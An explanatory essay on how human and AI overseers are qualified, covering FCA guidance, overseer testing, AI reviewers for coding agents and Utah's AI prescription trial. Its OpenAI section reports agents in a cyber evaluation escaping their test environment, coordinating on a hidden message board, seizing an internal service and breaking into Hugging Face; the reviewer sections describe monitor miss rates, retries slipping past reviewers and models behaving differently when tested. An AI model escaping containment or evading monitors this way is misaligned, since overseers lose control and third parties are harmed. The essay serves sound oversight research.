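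National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* says that the FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful instead of a box-ticking exercise. It also reports that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to report problems or challenge decisions. A competent overseer is not much use in such a firm, because she may notice that the model is refusing too many self-employed applicants and have nobody to tell.

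The FCA also favours clearly defined triggers for human oversight and escalation. For example, if a firm decides in advance that five similar complaints about one model in a week must go to the risk team, the person counting complaints needs less judgement and less courage than someone who has to decide alone when to report a problem.

The FCA warns firms not to rely too heavily on a "human in the loop", someone who steps in to prevent bad outcomes. If people might have to step in repeatedly, it says the firm should consider changing the model or how the model is used. On this point the FCA agrees with people who would rather improve the design than the overseer. The advice is sensible, although, as Bainbridge pointed out, a more reliable system gives the overseer less practice.

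Under Article 26, a European financial institution that complies with financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the duty to monitor its high-risk AI systems. This covers only monitoring, so the institution must still assign oversight to competent people.

### Checklists and tests

When Langer and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, European and international bodies were still developing standards for checking whether an organisation's overseers are good enough. The paper describes two ways to check, an auditor's checklist and an experiment, and places most realistic schemes between them.

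Suppose a bank has appointed someone to oversee its loan program. Langer and colleagues suggest that an auditor might check whether someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to trust AI too much, whether she has received adequate training on the system's abilities and limits, and whether there is a stop button. The bank meets all three conditions, so the auditor ticks the boxes and finishes in less than a morning.

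For an experiment, the auditor instead gives her 200 past applications with the program's decisions attached. Twenty of those decisions are wrong, because the program misread an income or counted a debt twice, and she doesn't know which. She catches 11 of the 20 errors and overturns 9 decisions that were right. Her miss rate is 45%, which the checklist gave no hint of. (With only 20 errors to go on, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%.)

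The bank might conclude that she is a mediocre overseer who still does some good, since 18 wrong decisions are left at the end instead of 20. But one decision in ten was wrong in the test, which is far more than any bank would tolerate in practice. If only one in a hundred is wrong in ordinary work, and she performs exactly as she did in the test, the result is quite different:

| | In the test | In ordinary work |
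|---|---|---|
| **Applications** | 200 | 1,000 |
| **Program's wrong decisions** | 20 | 10 |
| **Wrong decisions she catches** | 11 | 5 or 6 |
| **Right decisions she overturns** | 9 | About 50 |
| **Wrong decisions left at the end** | 18 | About 54 |

The bank would make over five times as many mistakes with her as without her. If all mistakes were equally bad, she would have to overturn fewer than about one in 180 correct decisions to do more good than harm. In practice, she would probably become less suspicious as errors became rarer, so she would overturn fewer correct decisions but miss more wrong ones. The auditor can measure this only by testing her with a realistic share of errors, which takes many more applications.

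An experiment can also help show whether errors come from a weak overseer or a weak design. Langer and colleagues suggest comparing oversight arrangements, such as different ways of explaining the system's output. The bank could show half its overseers the program's reasons for each decision and the other half only the decision. If both groups miss the same errors, the bank will gain little by replacing one overseer with another, and should look at what the application form leaves out.

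Tests like this are much more practical in a bank than in a control room. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% takes 59 real failures, and a control room operator might wait 20 years to see that many. An overseer who reviews 100 loans a day, one of them wrong, sees 59 errors in about 12 working weeks. The bank can also mix known errors into her ordinary work, so that she does not know when she is being tested.

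It is hard to test someone who oversees a lending program because the bank doesn't always know the right answers. A misread income is clearly an error, but if the program refuses someone who would have repaid the loan, nobody will ever find out. The overseer then gets none of the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought good intuition requires. Unfair decisions are even harder to identify because, as Langer and colleagues point out, there are several definitions of fairness and no system can satisfy all of them at once. A bank could therefore test an overseer thoroughly on arithmetic and learn nothing about whether she would notice discrimination, even though noticing it is one of the main reasons for having an overseer.

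The other objection is cost. Somebody who understands experiments on people has to design the test and interpret the results, and a test that works for loans may not work for hiring or medical scans. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since either a software update or a change of staff could make the last result worthless. Small companies may not be able to afford this. They may also hesitate to use an AI system at all if they cannot tell what counts as compliance.

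A checklist is cheap and quick, and it can catch obvious neglect, such as a system with no stop button or an overseer with no training. But without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass. Langer and colleagues worry particularly about companies that justify their oversight afterwards, because any approach can look like the best available in hindsight. It would be harder to accuse a bank of this if it chose its pass mark before testing its overseers.

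They suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it would not have prompted an experiment for the loan program's overseer, whose result was clear but misleading. It would be better to choose the method by what is at stake. An auditor might accept a checklist for a system that sorts job adverts but insist on an experiment for one that reads brain scans, even if every box is ticked.

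### What an overseer needs besides skill

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for explaining why an overseer misses things, which a miss rate does not do. The framework grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. It treats monitoring as a search for signs of trouble and identifies three points where that search can fail. The overseer may lack the right information, have it but not notice it, or notice it but misunderstand it.

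Training mainly helps with the second and third. If the loan program's screen never displays the income figure it used, training will not help the overseer see that the figure was wrong. An organisation that tests its overseers should therefore check whether they were shown the evidence of the errors they missed.

Someone who has understood the problem must still be able to act. Like the AI Act, Gaube and colleagues count authority and skill as part of this ability, but they add willingness, an accurate picture of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Employers are most likely to overlook willingness. An overseer may have written permission to override the program and still hesitate because her bonus depends on how many applications she clears. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and such targets can undo much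 of the benefit of a company's training.

The framework also divides oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects the AI-written report on one patient. A developer monitors whether the system is getting worse over thousands of patients and may retrain it, while a compliance officer checks that the hospital is meeting its legal obligations. These jobs require different knowledge. An excellent radiologist might never notice a slow decline in accuracy, because she sees only her own patients. A single certificate in "AI oversight" would have to be very long to cover all three jobs in any depth.

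Gaube and colleagues have turned their framework into a template for organisations to fill in, which includes the overseers' competence, authority, duties and priorities. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that two people shared the oversight and that each might leave it to the other. Interviewing either of them might not have uncovered this, since both could have been competent.

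A company can fill in the template well without its overseers catching any more errors. The template is useful because the company has to describe the job before choosing a person for it, much as a reactor company does when it analyses its operators' work. The framework has a stricter measure of success, which is whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe.

### Overseers at OpenAI

AI companies also need people to watch systems they have not released. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, inside a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Some got out and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

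OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating under reduced safeguards. The company had deliberately switched some off because, as its longer technical report explains, it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking for a technical reason. Both decisions made the companies rely more on the people watching.

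The technical report from OpenAI gives an unusually detailed account of what its staff noticed and when:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
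| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it with the break-in, tells Hugging Face and starts to contain it |

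The decision on 27 June is the most interesting one for the question of competence. The alert worked, and the people who investigated it correctly traced it to agents using an internal service to communicate and move around the network. In the terms of Gaube and colleagues, they had the information and noticed it. They seem to have misjudged what it meant.

The staff's judgement may have been more reasonable than it looks now. Agents in a cyber evaluation are supposed to attack things, so an alert about an attack is partly a sign that the test is running. Security responders usually want to know whether there is an intruder, so once the staff found that the activity came from the company's own experiment, they may have felt that they had solved the problem. This is a guess about their reasoning, but it suggests that overseers of such tests have to learn to tell an agent doing its task from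 one that has gone beyond it.

Information also failed to reach the people who might have connected it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board in early July or realise how significant the agents' communication was. Yet an internal team had seen it in May, and responders had seen it in June. A written rule that any unexpected communication between agents must be reported to a named person would have helped, whatever the skill of the staff on call. The FCA recommends this sort of trigger to banks.

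Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more gently that some early signals could, with hindsight, have led to an earlier response. It is separately reviewing how it handles incidents in training and testing. Both descriptions are fair, but neither establishes that the on-call staff were unqualified. They could have lacked knowledge of how agents behave, or known enough but had no clear threshold for stopping a run. It is also unclear from the word "advised" whether they could have stopped it themselves. More training would help if they lacked knowledge, but it would do little if they had no clear threshold or could not stop the run.

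There were also far too many agents for people to watch individually. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, or nearly ten a minute, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Reading every message and file at ten seconds each would take one person almost five working weeks, and many would have been hard to understand without seeing the agents' other work.

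Gaube and colleagues warn that people may be unable to oversee systems of many interacting agents in real time. If so, a company would have to change the supervisor's job rather than choose better people for it, for example by using other software to sort the agents' messages so that a person only has to look at a few. OpenAI's plans include monitoring the agents' written reasoning, which at this scale would almost certainly require AI reviewers. Supervisors would then also need to know when to distrust those reviewers.

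### Who investigated, and what they examined

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and obtained about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted what they estimated to be about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

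The report by Wijk and colleagues is valuable evidence about the agents but offers much less about the staff, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside the agreed scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) said that OpenAI had asked for an examination of 7 to 13 July only. Wijk and colleagues give an official period starting on 26 June, but nearly all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The on-call decision of 27 June was therefore within the official period but before most of the evidence, and a record of an agent's reasoning would not have explained that decision anyway.

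METR's investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task, so their investigation cannot independently confirm what OpenAI says about its own responders. In an update to its first public notice of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its understanding of what the models had done. That is a useful check on the technical account.

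Aviation and shipping investigators usually know more about people's training and experience than about what they were thinking. The Manawanui inquiry knew a great deal about the officers' postings and courses, but had to reconstruct their thinking from a few minutes of recorded speech. At OpenAI, investigators could read the reasoning of hundreds of agents, but their work did not cover how the company had responded.

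OpenAI also had more control over this investigation than a transport company normally has over an official one. It set the dates and could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that, while editing, they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. This openness makes the report easier to trust, although a regulator that could demand documents would have had less need to worry about this.

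METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would establish which safeguards were active, whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs, and whether the company's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.

To judge whether the overseers were competent, an investigator would also need the on-call roster, the staff's training records and any written rule for stopping a run. The most useful document would be a note from 27 June giving the reasons for letting the evaluation continue. Interviews could fill some of the gaps, but by August everyone involved knew what the agents had done next, which could affect how they remembered the decision.

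## Qualifying an AI system to oversee others

OpenAI's staff could not read everything that 1,200 agents wrote to each other in July, and companies now give some of this reviewing to other AI systems. An AI reviewer receives another system's proposed action or finished work, then approves it, flags it for someone to check, or stops it. Anyone who installs a reviewer has to decide whether it is fit for the job, as the shift manager does with his two candidates.

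Two developers have described in detail their reviewers for coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. A coding agent normally asks its user before doing anything risky, but many users stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they do object when a decision seems worth their time.

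### Reviewers for coding agents

OpenAI released a reviewer called Auto-review for its agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area that normally confines it to certain folders and keeps it off the network. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a second AI agent decides whether to allow it based on the user's instructions, the security policy and the likely effects. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer method in four of those cases and asked the user in three. Without the reviewer, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

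Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement, which became the default for many users in August. Fixed rules let through low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A quick AI filter checks the rest, and a slower check that reasons step by step re-examines whatever the filter would block. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve a bad command. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

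### How many flags are worth reading

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The reviewer catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.5 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones. Fewer than 5% of its flags are therefore correct, despite the 95% catch rate, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones.

The reviewer's value depends on who checks its flags. At two minutes each, 209 flags take seven hours to check, and the person checking them will typically read about 20 harmless ones for every harmful one. If she gets bored and approves half of the harmful actions flagged, she and the reviewer together stop fewer than five of the ten harmful actions.

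Anthropic published error rates for its quick filter alone and for both stages together. The table applies them to the same invented 10,000 actions.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | Harmless actions flagged | Flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 9.5 | 200 | 1 in 22 |
| Anthropic's quick filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1 in 92 |
| Anthropic's two stages together | 8.3 | 40 | 1 in 6 |

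The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through about one more harmful action in ten. OpenAI made a similar choice for another reviewer, which checks every code change inside the company. Engineers bypass a check that is slow or noisy, so OpenAI accepted that this reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults.

Both coding agents also avoid the seven hours of reading by having the agent respond to most refusals by looking for another way to do the task. A false alarm then only leads to a retry, but a retry also gives a harmful action another chance. If an agent made three independent attempts at the same harmful result, and each had a 5% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one would succeed 14% of the time. The limit on refusals therefore also reduces the risk of harm.

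A certificate for an AI reviewer would have to state both how often it misses harmful actions and how often it flags harmless ones, since a reviewer that flagged everything would never miss a harmful action. It should also state how common harmful actions were in the test. With the same error rates, almost a third of the flags would be justified if 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful instead of 10.

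### Testing a reviewer with planted failures

An AI reviewer is much easier to test than a control-room operator, who might wait 20 years to face enough real failures. Testers can give the reviewer a thousand prepared cases, change one detail and run them all again. They can also test it at any point in the kind of long session where people do badly.

Anthropic compared its AI reviewer with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. They stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

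This is strong evidence that an AI reviewer can beat a bored person, but weaker evidence that it can beat a careful one, because the testers had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic also sells the product, though it recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Claude Code's auto mode has had very different miss rates in different tests, which makes it difficult to qualify as an overseer. In an earlier account from Anthropic, it missed 5.7% of generated attempts to send private data elsewhere, but 17% of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which it missed 81%.

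| Test of Anthropic's reviewer | Harmful cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Outside stress test | 142 | 81% |

The tests do not all cover the same version, and the stress test was deliberately difficult. It put things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not allowed to change. It also counted harmful actions that the fixed rules had let through without sending them to the reviewer. Among actions of the kind the reviewer does examine, the miss rate was 70%, still far above Anthropic's figures.

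The 5.7% comes from 1,000 generated cases, so it is fairly precise, and the true rate for such cases is probably between 4% and 7%. The 52 real cases are more relevant, but with so few of them the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% measured on these real cases "the honest number". A buyer who saw only the 5.7% on a certificate would have little idea of what to expect when the agent misread an instruction.

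An AI reviewer's test results may also not hold if its instructions change. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August study by Kudum and colleagues in which AI code reviewers estimated how likely a change was to fail. Their estimates moved by up to 9.6 percentage points when the researchers told them what a mistake would cost, although the code and the evidence were identical. A company, or even a single user, can change the policy of OpenAI's reviewer, as the *Auto-review* documentation explains, and is then no longer using the reviewer that OpenAI tested.

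A reviewer may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models can do this. The reviewer might, like an operator in a simulator, be more careful than usual and flag borderline actions that it would approve in ordinary use.

Hiding planted cases in real work should help make a test resemble ordinary use. In a two-week trial for Anthropic, Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions, so most of what the reviewer read was genuine. Testers could also compare how often a reviewer flags harmless actions in the test and in ordinary use. If the rates differ widely, such as 5% and 0.4%, testers should not assume that the reviewer's miss rate in the test will hold in ordinary use.

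### What a track record adds

Results from ordinary use avoid some of these problems because nobody has to imitate real conditions. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer.

These figures are less conclusive than they look. People who turned on the reviewer may have given the agent different work from people who did not. Anthropic used another AI model to grade the harm. The comparison also left out sessions that Anthropic's safety systems failed to flag, so it would miss any harmful action that nobody noticed.

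Somebody also has to decide whether each of the reviewer's past decisions was right, because a track record of 100,000 approvals shows little if nobody knows how many were mistakes. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an OpenAI researcher said that the company had hired very experienced software engineers to judge an AI reviewer's comments, and that this was still very hard, even for them.

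OpenAI's approval rate has a related weakness. Its reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer seldom blocks actions that users want, but some of those users had probably approved actions without reading them. If the reviewer had refused one of those actions, its score would have dropped.

### When a new version replaces the old one

A developer can replace an AI reviewer overnight, whereas a human operator changes gradually. Even a better reviewer can miss attacks that the previous version caught. In work with Apollo Research, Anthropic strengthened a reviewer, and Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

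Suppose the old version had faced 1,000 attacks and missed 120. At the same rates, the new one would catch about 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 that the old one had stopped. Most customers would be safer, but a company whose work resembled those 18 cases would be worse off, and it could not have predicted this from its years of good results with the old version.

Test results go out of date quickly. Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test coding agents against hidden malicious instructions. Three Claude models each faced 720 attempts with the reviewer on, and none succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But according to a footnote in Anthropic's August article, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results.

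A certificate should cover only one version of the reviewer, and the developer should rerun the tests after every update. Testing this often would be impractical with people, but it is fairly easy with software. The developer should keep every case that an earlier version caught and check whether the new version still catches it. It should also rerun the tests when the agent under review changes, because a new agent may make kinds of mistakes that the reviewer has never faced.

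### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

A reviewer is most useful when it catches the other system's mistakes, but the two may fail on the same cases if the same company built them from similar models and training data. An agent told to "clean up old branches" might delete shared copies of a project when the user meant only those on her own computer. A reviewer that read the instruction the same way would approve the deletion, even if it caught 95% of harmful actions overall.

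Anthropic's analysis of its own reviewer's misses suggests that an AI reviewer may misjudge the same things as the agent it oversees. In most of the misses examined, the reviewer recognised that the command was dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission. The agent had often also misjudged how much the user had allowed. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

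There is little direct evidence about how AI systems review work by related models. Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, discusses a study of 248,641 proposed code changes and concludes that an AI reviewer makes fewer comments on work by an agent from the same product than on work by an agent from another. The reviewer may overlook faults typical of its own family, but the work may also have been better, or some products' reviewers may comment less in general. The number of comments isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

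Even a person and a machine can make some of the same errors. In the study with paid testers, Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 116 commands. The testers would have stopped about 16 of those if their errors had been unrelated to the reviewer's, but they stopped only six, evidently because some commands were harder for both. Together, the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 90% of the commands, barely more than the reviewer alone.

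A company that adds a second reviewer should test the pair on the same cases. If each reviewer misses 10% of problems, but the second misses half of those the first misses, the pair will miss 5%, not the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Some people have proposed extending medical licensing to AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, has called for a licensing framework for clinical AI. Utah has taken a step in that direction with a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions.

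Utah did not give the system a licence, however. Officials waived rules that bar AI from handling prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The contract, published as the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lasts 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement or approval. The state's licensing division agrees not to take action against the company for these renewals as long as the company keeps to the terms.

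The contract has three phases, which resemble the stages of entrustment in medical training. A doctor reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead reported that doctors would review the first 250 in each category of medication.

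This difference matters because the list covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). If each patient renews one drug, 250 patients would average little more than one per drug, and doctors might never see the system handle some of the rarer ones. A run of 250 decisions without a harmful error would rule out an overall error rate of about 1.2% or more, but it would be weak evidence about any one drug. The later sampling covers even less. If one renewal a month were harmful, reviewers who checked 5–10% of renewals would find one every 10 to 20 months on average.

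In practice, the state moved cautiously. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. Officials refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the department's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the system. There was no robust evidence yet that patients had benefited.

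TechTarget gives the results after five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| What the AI did | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended a renewal | 720 | 655 | 65, wanting more information first |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87, calling it overcautious |

When the AI refers a case to a doctor, it is doing something close to a reviewer's job. The doctors judged that 258 of the 1,000 cases needed more attention, and the AI referred 193 of them, or 75%. It recommended renewal for the other 65. Those cases were not necessarily dangerous, since a doctor might only have wanted a recent blood test, but the headline figure of 91% agreement does not show how often the AI missed cases where a doctor would have paused.

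### How far a practitioner's licence carries over

Parts of this scheme would suit an AI overseer. A licence could limit the overseer to certain tasks, as Utah does by excluding controlled drugs and new prescriptions. It could also let the overseer act alone only after people had checked its early decisions. A regulator could withdraw the licence if the results got worse.

The comparison is weaker for measuring success. Utah measures the AI's agreement with doctors, which makes sense if doctors are good at renewing prescriptions. Agreement with people would be a bad standard for a reviewer of coding agents, because Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. A prescribing system also produces useful evidence with nearly every patient, whereas an overseer's most important decisions may be ten in 10,000. Even a long supervised period might contain very few of them, so a licence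 would have to rely much more on planted failures.

A doctor's licence also relies on the doctor staying roughly the same from one week to the next. Michelle Mello of Stanford, in commentary summarised by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system after its approval without the same scrutiny. A faulty AI version can also do harm more widely than a careless doctor, who harms only her own patients, because every copy can make the same mistake on the same day. A licence for an AI overseer would therefore need stricter rules on updates than a doctor's licence has on retraining.

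Doctronic's contract mentions an AI overseer, a second model that acts as a "judge" and reviews all conversations with patients for quality and safety. The contract sets measures for the renewals, such as agreement with doctors, but none for the judge, so the monthly figures don't show whether it catches 95% of bad conversations or 20%.

Utah has since extended the approach to three more trials, announced in October, which cover physical therapy plans, acne treatment and more prescription renewals (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). These too begin with review by licensed professionals. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that outside evaluators will be involved. This improves on Doctronic's contract, which requires the reviewing doctors to be licensed but not independent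 of the company.

### Who answers for the overseer's mistakes

A doctor who wrongly renews a prescription may lose her licence or face a lawsuit. Neither can happen to software, so a person or a company has to be responsible for its mistakes. Doctronic's contract makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and preserves injured patients' right to sue. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the company also has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor.

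The contract protects the doctor named on the prescription from action by the licensing division if she only lent her name and had no contact with the patient. This seems fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it means that nobody's own licence depends on the renewal being right. Mello still considers the company's accountability unclear, and Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, from an American law firm, lists other open questions, including what responsibility a pharmacist has when an AI made the decision.

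Responsibility is even less clear when the AI only reviews another AI's work. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's customer records after an AI reviewer approves the command. An employee gave the agent a vague instruction, the employer turned the reviewer on, and the developer built both systems. The developer can point to warnings like that of Trębacz and colleagues, who say that nobody should treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security. Anthropic says something similar about its own reviewer.

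Responsibility could reasonably be divided according to who controlled what. The employer should answer for giving an agent access to the customer records, for deciding whether anybody would check the flags, and for any changes it made to the reviewer's policy. The developer should answer for the accuracy of the published error rates and for telling customers when an update changed them. If the employer had known about a 17% miss rate and still kept no backup, blaming the developer would be hard to justify.

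Unlike those who examined the McCain's qualification cards, investigators could at least give the same version of the reviewer the same inputs many times to see how often it approved the deletion, then change the employee's wording and try again. This is possible only if the employer kept the inputs and the developer kept the old version, so a contract for an AI overseer should require both.
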